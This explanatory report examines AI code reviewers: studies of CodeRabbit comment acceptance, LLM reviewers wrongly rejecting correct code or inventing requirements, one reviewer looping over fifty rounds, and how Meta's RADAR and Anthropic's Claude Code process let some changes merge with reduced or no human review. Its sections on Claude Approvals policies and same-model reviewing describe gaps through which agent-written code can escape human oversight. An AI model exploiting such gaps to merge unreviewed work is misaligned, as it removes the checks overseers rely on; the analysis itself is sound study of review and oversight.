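With GPT-4 models, each approach has one tool that did fairly well and one that did badly. CodeRabbit's tool also gave its model more than 400 words of instructions, including one to avoid generalities, while ChatGPT-CodeReview's prompt called for "a brief code review" and its comments were often vague. Attaching comments to the right lines surely helps an author find the problem, but four tools are too few to separate this effect from that of the instructions. ChatGPT-CodeReview was the only tool with enough comments from both model families to compare, and authors addressed three times as large a share of its comments when it used GPT-4. Sun and colleagues still give the choice of model little weight because it ranked low in their statistical analysis. Today's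 models are far better than either family, so the low rates in this study are out of date.

For ChatGPT-CodeReview, developers addressed 12.8% of comments from requested reviews and 6.8% of those from automatic ones. For code-review-gpt the figures were 22.2% and 0.5%, but the 22.2% is only 4 comments out of 18. With all the tools combined, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also counted a review as requested whenever the project had set a condition for running the tool, such as a label on the pull request, so some of these reviews may have started without anybody asking. Anyone who did ask presumably wanted advice and had time to read it.

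The case for short comments is the weakest. The correlation Sun and colleagues found for length falls below their threshold for a meaningful one. Cynthia and colleagues also found that useful comments were slightly shorter, with a median of 356 characters against 405, but the effect was negligible.

Sun and colleagues also describe an AI reviewer changing an experienced developer's mind. The developer had written a test for a function that thins out measurements taken over time. CodeRabbit's tool suggested also checking that the first and last times stayed exactly the same. He refused, and when the tool persisted, he explained that rounding would make an exact check fail. The tool then proposed allowing a difference of up to 0.02 seconds, and he added that version.

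The developer's objections mattered as much as the tool's design, though the researchers present this as a well-designed tool successfully persuading him. If he had applied the first suggestion with a click, the project would have gained a test that fails on correct code. Copilot couldn't have revised its suggestion this way, because it doesn't see replies to its comments.

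## CodeRabbit: what developers replied to AI comments in 239 projects

CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, reads the replies to its comments and can store what developers tell it for later reviews. By March 2026 it had more than 200,000 installations on GitHub. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had answered. The developers accepted 36.4% of them, rejected 56.3% and referred 7.3% to another person. Fewer than one in ten comments received an answer, and these percentages cover only those.

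### How CodeRabbit builds a comment

When someone opens a pull request, CodeRabbit copies the whole repository into an isolated environment and builds a code graph, a map of which parts of the program depend on which others. If the author changes `order_total` in the online shop, the graph shows that the checkout page calls it, even if that page isn't in the diff. CodeRabbit also runs outside checkers on the code, more than 50 according to its *The System Behind Every Review Comment*. It looks up earlier pull requests and linked issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and tasks), and it can search the web for a library's current documentation.

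Open-source projects may get less of this context than companies do. By default, CodeRabbit uses the issue trackers Jira and Linear only for private repositories, according to its *Knowledge Base overview*.

One AI agent then proposes comments and others filter them. Xu (2026) writes in *Explainable reviews*, on the company's blog, that the filtering agents compare each comment with the team's guidelines, settings and preferences. CodeRabbit's *Overview* lists five severity levels for the remaining comments, from "Critical" to "Info", and advertises one-click fixes.

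CodeRabbit gets the team's preferences partly from stored notes that the company calls learnings. CodeRabbit's *Learnings* gives an example in which the AI reviewer recommends nested error handling in a login component. A developer replies that nesting makes faults harder to trace and that the team prefers to return early with an error code. CodeRabbit saves this preference as an instruction and loads the relevant instructions each time it prepares a comment.

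A stored note can also suppress a correct warning. Suppose CodeRabbit asks for a check on negative prices in `order_total`, and the author replies that the checkout form already rejects them. If the shop later takes orders that bypass the form, the note may keep CodeRabbit from repeating the warning, even though it would now be correct. By default, new notes from developers' replies need no approval. Administrators can impose a waiting period of up to 30 days, after which any note that nobody has rejected takes effect automatically. On the hosted service, a note from an open pull request applies only to that pull request until it merges.

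In October 2026, CodeRabbit (2026) gave the name Autofix to a feature that repeatedly addresses review comments and fixes failing tests until the pull request is ready. A measure based on code changes will count a comment as accepted when Autofix changes the code in response, even if no developer has considered the comment.

### What developers replied

The comments were posted between September 2023, when CodeRabbit was released, and September 2025. The researchers sorted 297 exchanges by hand and had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, sort the other 30,776. On the hand-sorted sample, the model's agreement with the researchers was 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

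| Developer's response | Comments | Share of answered comments |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 11,297 | 36.4% |
| Referred to another person | 2,276 | 7.3% |
| Rejected because the problem didn't exist | 7,570 | 24.4% |
| Rejected because the code was a deliberate trade-off | 4,141 | 13.3% |
| Rejected as a matter of preference | 3,204 | 10.3% |
| Rejected as outside the pull request's purpose | 1,763 | 5.7% |
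| Rejected because the matter was already dealt with | 822 | 2.6% |

Developers therefore considered about a quarter of the answered comments false positives. Lin and colleagues group these with the last two rows as invalid suggestions, which make up 58.0% of rejections. In one place they give 58.0% as the share of all comments, but the correct share of answered comments is 32.7%.

The labels depend on what developers wrote, not on whether the code changed, so a promise to fix the problem later counted as acceptance. GPT-5.1 had instructions to label a reply as a rejection unless it showed agreement or an intention to act, or tagged another person. A developer who asked CodeRabbit to explain its comment could therefore have counted as rejecting it.

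The researchers also did not test whether developers were right to reject a comment. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a page might keep loading more results forever. The developer replied that the loop would end because the server determines whether there is another page. That is a good answer as long as the server determines this correctly.

In 43.4% of the false positives, CodeRabbit had misinterpreted the code it was commenting on. For example, it reported that a file failed to import two tools, although the author had removed the function that used them. In another 43.0%, it lacked information about how the whole system was meant to work. Only 10.3% occurred because it lacked code from other files. A better code graph would mainly help with this last group, so it wouldn't remove most of the false positives.

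The share of answered comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month, or 12.5 points over the 25 months, while rejections fell at about the same rate. A shrinking share of the rejections were for invalid suggestions, and a growing share were for deliberate trade-offs. This fits CodeRabbit getting better at analyzing code while it still lacked information about what developers intended. Changes in which projects used CodeRabbit or which developers replied could also have contributed. The models behind AI reviewers have improved a great deal since the study period, so the 36.4% acceptance rate is probably too low for CodeRabbit today.

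### The comments without a reply

Lin and colleagues selected projects where developers had addressed CodeRabbit by name in more than 20 pull requests. They also required a common programming language and a permissive licence, which left 239 projects. From these they collected 332,693 CodeRabbit comments that had opened a discussion of particular lines. Developers replied to only 31,073 of them, or 9.3%.

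A developer who agrees with a comment can fix the code and write nothing. One who disagrees has more reason to reply, especially if an explanation may stop the tool from raising the matter again. But developers can also ignore a bad comment, so silence doesn't show which of the two happened. If developers accepted a share *s* of the 301,620 unanswered comments, the overall rate would be:

Overall acceptance = (11,297 + *s* × 301,620) ÷ 332,693

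| Unanswered comments accepted | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.4% |
| 19% | 21% |
| 28% | 29% |
| 36.4% | 36.4% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 100% | 94.1% |

The replies alone can't narrow this range, but the 19% is close to the 19.2% that Sun and colleagues found for CodeRabbit's older open-source tool, the highest rate among the four tools they studied.

The 28% is calculated from figures by Zhong and colleagues, whose 300 projects used several AI reviewers, including CodeRabbit. When an AI reviewer commented on human-written code, 24.5% of threads led to a related code change without any reply. About 86% of AI-started threads had no reply, so developers acted on roughly 28% of the unanswered comments (24.5 ÷ 86). The 28% includes only changes still in the code when the pull request merged, so it excludes fixes that developers postponed.

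A rate of 70% for the unanswered comments would be similar to the resolution rates of Copilot and Cursor on open-source Python projects, but those rates include threads that people closed without changing anything. An overall rate between 20% and 40% seems most plausible for the period, though the evidence comes from other tools and projects.

CodeRabbit itself can measure this better. Since September 2026, its enterprise customers have been able to download the severity, category and recorded outcome of each comment on merged pull requests, whether or not anyone replied. The usefulness of this data depends on how CodeRabbit decides that a comment has been resolved.

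### Comments on behaviour and on maintainability

About three quarters of the answered comments were functional, meaning that they concerned what the program does when it runs. The rest concerned how easy the code is to understand and change. Developers rejected almost the same share of each, but for different reasons:

| | Functional | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|
| Answered comments | 23,581 | 7,492 |
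| Accepted | 36.5% | 35.8% |
| Referred to another person | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| Rejected as invalid | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Rejected as against the team's practice or intentions | 21.1% | 31.6% |

A developer can disprove a functional comment if it is wrong. A proposal to shorten a function is harder to refute, and a developer who rejects one usually says that she prefers the longer version. In one exchange, CodeRabbit suggested replacing a list of nearly identical tests with a loop, and the developer replied that the existing tests were still readable.

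Some functional comments were correct but came at the wrong time. When CodeRabbit suggested handling errors from a request to another system, one developer replied, "No error handling intended during this prototype phase." The comment would have been useful if the prototype had later been deployed unchanged.

Among the large categories, comments on how code interacts with libraries, databases and other parts of a system had the highest rate of invalid comments, at 40.8%. The AI reviewer most needs information from outside the diff when making these comments. Lin and colleagues also point out high acceptance rates for comments on naming, visual layout and testing, but these three categories contain only 21 comments in total.

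Comments about functional defects, in the narrower sense of missing or wrongly implemented features, made up 43.3% of the answered comments, a much larger share than in human reviews. Developers accepted 36.2% of these comments and rejected 35.8% as invalid, so they spent time on about one invalid comment for each one they accepted. Whether that time is justified depends on whether the accepted comments prevent serious failures or mostly concern unlikely cases, but the study didn't record how much each fault mattered.

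### Predicting which comments developers will reject

Lin and colleagues also tried to predict a rejection before the developer sees the comment. They trained small language models on the 30,776 exchanges that GPT-5.1 had labelled and tested them on the 297 that people had. The best was Qwen3-4B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which received the comment and the diff. Of the comments it marked for rejection, developers had rejected 68% (its precision), and it caught 87% of all rejected comments (its recall). The F1 score combines the two:

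F1 = 2 × 0.68 × 0.87 ÷ (0.68 + 0.87) ≈ 0.76

Large models without this training did worse. GPT-5.1 scored between 6% and 24%, mainly because it predicted very few rejections.

An F1 of 76% is probably only a small improvement over predicting rejection every time. If 56.3% of the test comments were rejections, as in the full dataset, that approach would have a precision of 56.3%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 72%. Some of the other trained models scored lower than that, at 66% to 68%.

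Applied to 100 typical answered comments, the best model would give roughly this result:

| | Developer would reject | Developer would accept or refer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 56 | 44 | 100 |
| Withheld by the filter | 49 | 23 | 72 |
| Still posted | 7 | 21 | 28 |

With the filter, developers would read far fewer bad comments, and the share of comments they accepted or discussed would rise from 44% to about 74%. But they would also miss more than half of the comments they would have accepted or discussed. A team could make the filter withhold fewer comments by requiring a higher predicted chance of rejection, or by exempting comments about security or data loss.

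Like Atlassian's ranker, the filter learns from developers' decisions, whether or not they were right. If teams often dismiss requests for error handling early in development, the filter may withhold the same request when the code is about to be deployed. Its training data also contain no unanswered comments, which are the great majority of those it would have to classify.

Predicting whether a comment is true would avoid some of these problems, but that is also difficult for models. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) tested whether models could separate 229 technically sound review comments from 130 plausible but faulty ones. The baseline models recognised most of the sound comments but only 2% to 21% of the faulty ones. To reject a plausible comment, a model may have to trace the code through the repository, which takes much more work than reading the comment and diff. Lin and colleagues left out filters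 that do this because they would take about as much work as a second review.

### How often AI reviewers are wrong

A developer's reply is indirect evidence of whether a comment is correct. Researchers can test AI reviewers directly by giving them code already known to be correct or faulty. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o (November 2024 version) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 492 short Python programs that AI tools had written in early 2023, 234 of them correct and 258 faulty. The models had to judge each program and correct it if needed, and the researchers ran the original tests on the result.

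| With a description of the task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict correct | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Faulty programs successfully corrected | 67.8% | 54.3% |
| Correct programs made faulty | 10.4% | 13.5% |

Without a description, the models had to infer what each program was for, and in the worst case they damaged 24.8% of the correct programs.

The figures in the last row are small but important, because most code that people submit for review probably works. Suppose an author submits 100 functions, 10 of them faulty, and applies every suggestion. At GPT-4o's rates, she would repair about 7 of the 10 and break about 9 of the other 90, leaving 12 or 13 faulty functions instead of 10. If she ran good tests on each suggestion first, she could keep the repairs and reject the changes that break working code.

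Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, looked at how often models reject correct code. They paired a correct and a faulty solution for each of more than 700 programming tasks and asked five models whether the code met the requirement. In one version the model answered only yes or no, and in another it also had to explain any fault and fix it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, the models wrongly rejected these shares of the correct solutions:

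| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 48.8% |

Asking for a fix seems to have made the models look harder for something to fix. This matters for suggested changes because an AI reviewer that posts them must write replacement code as well as give a verdict. In nearly half of the false rejections, the model claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would expose it. In another 14%, it invented a requirement.

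However, a later replication found much lower rates. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (November 2026) audited the test programs and ran six AI reviewers on them. The reviewers wrongly rejected 10.6% of the supposedly correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 16.0% when they also had to explain it and propose a fix. Jin and Chen's equivalent averages were 41.9% and 60.7%. Many of the rejections in the replication were also of programs that turned out to be defective. In 2,082 pairs of verdicts on programs that were actually correct, the rates were 3.7% and 5.9%. Asking for explanations and fixes still increased false rejections, but the older percentages greatly exaggerate how often current reviewers make this mistake.

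Even a low error rate can produce many false comments. A reviewer that examines 1,000 functions, finds all 50 faulty ones and wrongly rejects 5.9% of the other 950 would post 50 correct comments and 56 false ones. Developers called a quarter of answered CodeRabbit comments false positives, but this doesn't mean that CodeRabbit misjudges a quarter of the code it reads.

Jin and Chen reduced false rejections with a filter that tests both the original program and the model's proposed fix. If both pass and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary, so the filter accepts the original. For GPT-4o on MBPP, another set of Python tasks, false rejections fell from 88.7% to 40.0%, while the share of faulty programs accepted rose only from 0% to 0.4%. But the filter used the benchmark's own tests, which also helped define which programs were correct. In a real project with incomplete tests, the filter would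 probably help less and accept more faulty programs.

### AI and human suggestions compared

In the open-source projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human ones. But AI reviewers gave them more than three times as many suggestions to consider (88,011 compared with 25,673), so the numbers adopted were almost equal, at about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people.

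The gap was similar for defects (16.7% for AI reviewers and 53.7% for humans) and for general improvements to the code (16.8% and 59.2%), so AI reviewers choosing less popular subjects doesn't explain it. Human suggestions that passed on knowledge of the project, such as the new name of a class, had the highest rate, at 75.8%, but AI reviewers made hardly any suggestions of this kind.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why developers turned down 383 AI suggestions that had received a response. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem differently, so the 16.6% understates how often AI comments led to a fix.

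To see what adopted suggestions did to the code, the researchers measured files before and after applying 5,518 AI suggestions and 3,467 human ones. One of the measures was cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program and rises when somebody adds a condition. These are the average changes, multiplied by 1,000 to make them easier to read:

| Change per 1,000 adopted suggestions | AI | Human |
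|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +241 | +87 |
| Executable statements | +93 | +33 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | +44 | −63 |

A single suggestion therefore makes very little difference, but a project that adopts thousands will have slightly longer and more complicated code than if people had made the suggestions. The pattern varied by tool, and adopted suggestions from the AI reviewer Greptile reduced complexity by almost one path each.

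Added complexity can be useful. If the online shop adopts an AI reviewer's check that rejects a quantity of zero, the new condition adds a path that the program needs. Putting the same check where only valid quantities can reach it gives later readers one more condition to understand without helping customers. Both additions count the same in the measurements, and Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether the adopted code contained fewer faults.

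## Meta and Anthropic: changes merged with less human review or none

CodeRabbit comments on pull requests and leaves the decision to merge to people. At Meta and Anthropic, software now also decides whether a colleague must review certain changes. Meta reports that the changes it handles this way cause far fewer failures than its other changes. Anthropic's Claude Code team reports that it now reverts a smaller share of its pull requests. Neither company has published a comparison showing what human reviewers would have caught.

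### More code than reviewers could read

Both companies reduced human review because AI agents were producing code faster than people could review it. At Meta, the number of significant lines in each change merged by a person grew by 105.9% in a year, according to Adams and colleagues. Each developer also submitted 51% more changes a month, and AI agents accounted for over 80% of that increase. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer was giving colleagues about three times as much code to read (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give the amount. In some large groups, thousands of changes were waiting for review.

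Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer there had grown 200% in a year. Anthropic's customers complained that developers were skimming many pull requests. At that stage, in spring 2026, Anthropic presented its AI reviewer as support for human reviewers, and the tool did not approve pull requests (InfoQ, 2026). Changes to Anthropic's main repository then rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Lunt, 2026).

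### How RADAR selects changes

Meta's system is called RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. It first sorts changes by who or what wrote them, because each source has its own entry conditions and its own limit on risk:

| Source of the change | Entry condition | Usual risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| A program that makes the same fixed edit in many files | People have approved the program | none |
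| A program that has a language model write each edit | People have approved its settings | safest 20% |
| An AI agent following stored instructions | No incidents in 60 days, few reverts, few rejections by people | safest 20%, or 50% for trusted instructions |
| A human author | A suitable role and a place on an on-call rota | safest 5% |

The limits are based on the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a change is to cause a failure in the running product. RADAR ranks changes by this score, so a limit of P20 admits only the safest 20%, and P50 admits the safest half. Each part of the company can set its own limits, and one has effectively switched the score off for AI-written changes.

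Apart from the fixed edits, which skip the individual AI review, a change has to pass three kinds of check:

1. *Fixed rules* exclude open-source code, code that affects financial reporting and anything that needs a special review.
2. *The risk score* has to be within the limit.
3. *An AI reviewer* reads the code and sorts each edit into safe or risky categories. Safe ones include formatting, documentation, added tests and the removal of unused code. The reviewer must rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher, and a single sign of risk sends the change to a person.

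In the online shop, RADAR might approve the removal of a function that nothing calls. It should send the correction from `total > 50` to `total >= 50` to a person, because it changes what customers pay. Both edits are tiny, which makes it harder for the AI reviewer to recognise that the second one changes a business rule.

Approved AI-written changes merge after a delay, during which a person can reject them. If a human-written change passes, its author can merge it immediately and have a colleague read it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, no colleague has to read it.

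### Moving the risk limit

Meta relaxed a limit from P25 to P50, so that the safest half of changes could qualify instead of the safest quarter. RADAR's approval rate afterwards was 60.3%, but Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier rate, so the size of the gain is unknown.

Meta concludes that the wider limit did not make the system less safe, but it reports reverts and incidents only for the whole rollout. As with a lower confidence threshold at Google, the changes that a wider limit lets in can be worse than the overall rate suggests. To judge the new limit, Meta would need the incident rate for changes between P25 and P50 alone.

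### Low failure rates and the choice of changes

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that these changes were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate. RADAR could have achieved these low rates merely by choosing safe changes.

The paper's own description of the risk score shows how far choosing can go. As an example of its performance, the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that cause incidents. Applied to 100,000 changes and 100 incidents, that gives:

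| | Changes | Incidents | Incidents per 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% | 10,000 | 60 | 60 |
| The rest | 90,000 | 40 | 4.4 |

The incident rate in the larger group is almost 14 times lower, although review was the same for both groups. RADAR selects much more narrowly than this. It usually takes only the safest half or fifth of AI-written changes, favours edits to things like comments and unused code, and excludes instructions that have caused an incident in the past 60 days. Selection alone could quite plausibly produce a fiftyfold difference. This explanation is also consistent with the gap being much wider for incidents, which the score was built to predict, than for reverts.

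A smaller problem is that the paper divides reverts and incidents by the number of changes RADAR reviewed. RADAR merged only 62% of those, and a change that never merges can't be reverted. If none of the remaining 38% merged by another route, the revert rate per merged change would be about 54% of the rate for other changes instead of 33%, and the incident rate would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes. Some of that 38% probably did merge after human review, so the true adjustment should be smaller.

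The case for dropping human review depends on whether a person would have caught the faults that RADAR let through. The only direct evidence is in a footnote. Experts at Meta examined the incidents and seem to have judged that a human reviewer would have detected none of them, though the footnote's wording is awkward. This is encouraging, but the company's own staff made the judgement afterwards, and it doesn't cover reverts.

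A randomised trial would be much better. Meta could take changes that have passed every RADAR check, send a random tenth of them to human reviewers anyway, and compare later reverts and incidents with the rest. The two groups would be equally risky on average, so any difference would come from the human review. Both groups would need to be large because faults are rare. If 1% of the changes without human review were later reverted, compared with 0.8% of those with it, Meta would need roughly 35,000 changes in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. RADAR handles up to 25,000 changes a day, so Meta could easily collect enough to compare reverts, but comparing incidents would take longer.

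An easier option is to compare changes just above and just below a risk limit. Changes at the 49th and 51st percentiles are almost equally risky, but only the first can merge without a reviewer. The comparison would show what review adds near the limit, where Meta has to decide whether to relax it further.

RADAR seems to save waiting time, but these figures are also hard to use. Its changes spent 35% less time in review than those reviewed by people. The median time to close reportedly fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a duration can't fall by more than 100%. Perhaps human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would make the fall about 77%. Simple changes would tend to close sooner even under human review, so RADAR may not account for the whole difference.

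### How the Claude Code team reviews a change

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and Claude writes about 90% of its code. The team that builds it wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. As of October 2026, a pull request goes through these stages:

1. *Before submission*, Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A separate agent, which hasn't seen the conversation that produced the code, reviews the diff.
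2. *AI review* begins once the pull request is open. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. Findings that survive the vote appear on the pull request in order of severity.
3. *A security review* runs separately. In this team's setup, an open finding from either review blocks the merge, as does a failed test.
4. *A risk classifier* decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve.
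5. *A merge queue* repeats the checks on the latest version of the shared code.
6. *Release* is gradual. Anthropic's employees use the new code first, usually behind a switch that can turn it off, and the team can quickly undo a change that causes trouble.

According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's commentary on the process, some files always need human review, including billing code and the program's automatic updater. The team also turns past incidents into tests for the AI reviewer and keeps a change to the reviewer only if its score improves. This is a better target than the acceptance rates other companies use, because incidents are real faults, regardless of what developers thought of the reviewer's comments.

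The AI reviewer could also keep a pull request in review indefinitely, because each fix gave it new code to criticise. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

Voting should reduce false positives, but by how much depends on whether the voters make different mistakes. If each of three verifiers wrongly accepts 20% of false findings, and their errors are independent, a majority accepts about 10%:

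3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If all three make exactly the same mistakes, the majority still accepts 20%. A vote also can't recover a bug that none of the searching agents reported.

This is paddo's main objection, since every reviewer in the process is Claude. He has models from other companies review code after Claude has reviewed it, and his logs from five weeks contain 51 such reviews. In 29 of them, the other model found a serious bug that Claude then confirmed. One bug made the program count a refund twice after a payment timed out.

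His numbers are rough, as he says. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews. He also didn't have Claude review the same changes again, and a second Claude review might have found some of the same bugs. Still, asking a different model is an easy precaution, and most public projects with AI review don't take it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 pull requests in which an AI product had reviewed work by an AI agent. In 84% of them, the same product did both. The data include only AI reviews, so many of these pull requests may also have had a human reviewer.

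### Twice the pull requests and a lower revert rate

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests the Claude Code team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. Anthropic made this before-and-after comparison itself, and it sells the AI reviewer involved.

Users notice the number of faults, and the total number of reverts may not have fallen. If the team had reverted 50 of 1,000 merged pull requests, then 60 of 2,000, the revert rate would have dropped by 40%, from 5% to 3%, even though there were 10 more reverts.

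Better review is only one possible explanation for the lower rate. Claude models improved over the summer, so the code may have contained fewer faults. Agents may also have split the work into smaller pull requests, or produced more routine ones that seldom go wrong. The team can also switch off a faulty feature or fix it with another pull request, and neither counts as a revert. Developers have less reason to revert as agents make fixes faster.

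The team sensibly tracks how long each pull request waits for people to review it and how many of them approve it, and uses the rates of reverts and incidents to limit how far it cuts human review. If those rates rise, Wang and colleagues write, "we haven't saved human time, we've only moved it". The published figures suggest that this hasn't happened so far, but they can't show whether keeping more human review would have lowered the revert rate further.

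### Claude Ship and the policy file

Anthropic began offering a similar process to customers on 23 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes a beta with three parts. Code Review posts findings. PR Steward repairs failed tests, resolves merge conflicts and responds to review comments, but is designed not to approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals applies a policy the team keeps in a repository file.

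For the online shop, the file might begin like this, adapted from an example in Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*:

```
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Pricing takes two people, and Claude doesn't approve."
    paths: ["pricing/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
```

The `seats` are the people who have to approve. The author can fill one of them, so this rule requires approval from one colleague. In `observe` mode, the tool reports the policy's result but normally doesn't block a merge, so a team can try out its rules. A rule can also depend on the size of the change or on a model's estimate of its risk. If several rules match, the strictest one applies.

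Anthropic documents three ways a team can easily end up with less review than it intended. With `seats: 1`, the author can fill the only seat. With `seats: 0`, an agent's pull request can merge without anyone looking at it. A rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a code review by itself, so Claude can approve an unreviewed change unless the team also makes approval depend on Code Review passing.

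The tool reads its policy from the main version of the code, so an author can't relax the rules for a pull request by editing the policy in that same pull request. But *Claude Approvals* (Mawer, 2026) points out that the more permissive starter policy doesn't guard the files that instruct a team's AI agents. A change to those files can affect everything the agents write later, so even a one-line change deserves a human reviewer.

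### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a paper by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, provides better evidence on what AI reviewers miss. It introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark built from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. The researchers traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, then gave AI reviewers that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from one company's private code.

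The best reviewer used Claude Opus 5. On the open-source tasks, it identified the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. Newer models have come out since, so the rate has probably risen again.

Half of the open-source bugs were ones that human reviewers had caught before the merge, and the AI found 79.6% of these. The other half had got past human review, and it found 64.2%. Neither percentage can be compared with a human score, because people had by definition caught all of one half and none of the other. But the two can be combined to estimate what would happen without human reviewers. Suppose that people catch 60 of every 100 bugs:

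| Reviewers | Bugs caught per 100 |
|---|---|
| People only | 60 |
| AI only | 0.796 × 60 + 0.642 × 40 ≈ 73 |
| People and AI | 60 + 0.642 × 40 ≈ 86 |

At these rates, the AI alone would do better than people alone unless people caught more than about 76 of the 100 bugs. That is a serious argument for machine review, but the table gives an equally strong reason to keep both, because removing the people would let 12 or 13 more bugs through. But the last row assumes that people search as well as before, and they may look mainly where the AI points.

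The calculation also favours the AI in other ways. The benchmark measures how many known bugs the reviewers find, not how many false alarms they raise. Finding a bug also helps only if somebody acts on the right comment. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on the company's private code, which is closer to Meta's and Anthropic's situation, partly because recognising a bug there more often required knowledge from outside the diff.

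AI reviewers also did worse on large pull requests and those that mixed several kinds of files. This supports having machines review only small, simple changes, as RADAR is meant to do. In some failures, the AI had relied on a misleading pull request description or code comment. An agent that misinterprets its task may also describe its work incorrectly, so a reviewer that relies on the description can repeat the mistake. The reviewers rarely ran the code to check it, and the best model did so in fewer than a tenth of its steps.

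### Faster decisions in open-source projects

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* examines 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects. They span purely human review, a period of simpler language-model reviewers, and the current use of AI agents. Projects that adopted AI gradually and those that moved quickly to agents both reached decisions faster when agents took part, especially when an agent started the review or several were involved. Review quality did not consistently improve.

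These are associations, since projects chose when to use an agent and for which pull requests. The result does not support the hope that AI agents free people to review more thoroughly by taking over routine checks, though a faster decision of the same quality would still be a gain.

Projects merge pull requests less often when only machines have reviewed them than when only humans have. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests from AI coding agents that had received comments but no formal verdict. Projects merged 127 of the 281 with only machine comments (45.2%) and 804 of the 1,176 with only human comments (68.4%). They closed 34.9% of the first group and 21.6% of the second without merging, and the rest were still open.

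The researchers conclude that AI reviewers can't replace people, but cause and effect may be reversed. A maintainer who isn't interested in a pull request won't comment on it or merge it, so it gets only machine comments. Failing to merge also isn't necessarily a bad outcome if the code was poor.

The study also attributes the difference to noisy comments. In 60.2% of the 98 closed pull requests with only machine reviews, fewer than about a third of the comments dealt with matters such as crashes, security or design. But the study didn't analyse comments on the 127 merged pull requests, and if those were just as noisy, noise can't explain the difference. The most common machine reviewer, which appeared in 36 of the 98, was GitHub's security scanner, not a general AI reviewer. The study is therefore weak evidence about the systems at Meta and Anthropic, which choose low-risk changes and have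 many further checks.

### The cases for and against machine approval

The main argument for machine approval is that a person who has to approve dozens of agent-written pull requests a day will skim many of them, so their approval adds a delay without much of a check. If a machine approved the routine ones, the reviewer could have time to read the risky ones properly. AI reviewers also find many bugs that people miss, and releasing changes gradually limits the damage from bugs that get through.

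Skipping human review for routine changes relies on the system to recognise which changes are routine, and small edits can have large effects. If the system wrongly rates a risky change as safe, the change skips the reviewer who might have noticed the mistake. Quick rollback helps only with faults that somebody notices and can undo. If a bug gives customers a double discount, the team can revert the code, but the shop has already lost the money, and nobody can take back leaked personal data.

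Review also teaches people about the code, and less human review means less of this learning. Adams and colleagues consider the loss acceptable for now, because RADAR's changes differ from those people usually review, but they expect that may change as RADAR covers more. According to InfoQ, nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of the program any longer. That could make the remaining human reviews less effective, since people find faults more easily in code they know.

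Mawer proposes that risk classifiers should only add reviewers, never remove them. Under that rule, a classifier's mistake can't leave a change with less review than it would have had without the classifier. But people would still have to approve every routine change, the workload that led both companies to automate. His rule seems right for code where a fault would do serious or permanent damage. For formatting, documentation and unused code, machine approval is a reasonable risk as long as people regularly check a random sample of what the machine approved.

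### When an AI approval counts on GitHub

If administrators let Copilot approve pull requests, its approval can satisfy a project's approval requirement, as a colleague's would. Administrators can limit this to certain files, and a company can forbid it for all its projects. Without this permission, Copilot only assesses whether a pull request is ready to approve. GitHub says new commits cancel Copilot's approval, so an author can't get one version approved and merge another.

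Claude's approval can also count as the one approving review that a GitHub rule requires, if the team's policy allows Claude to approve changes. A rule meant to ensure that a second person looks at every change may then be satisfied even though no second person has looked. Companies that have promised customers or auditors such a check need to reread their rules before turning the feature on.

### Who answers for a merged fault

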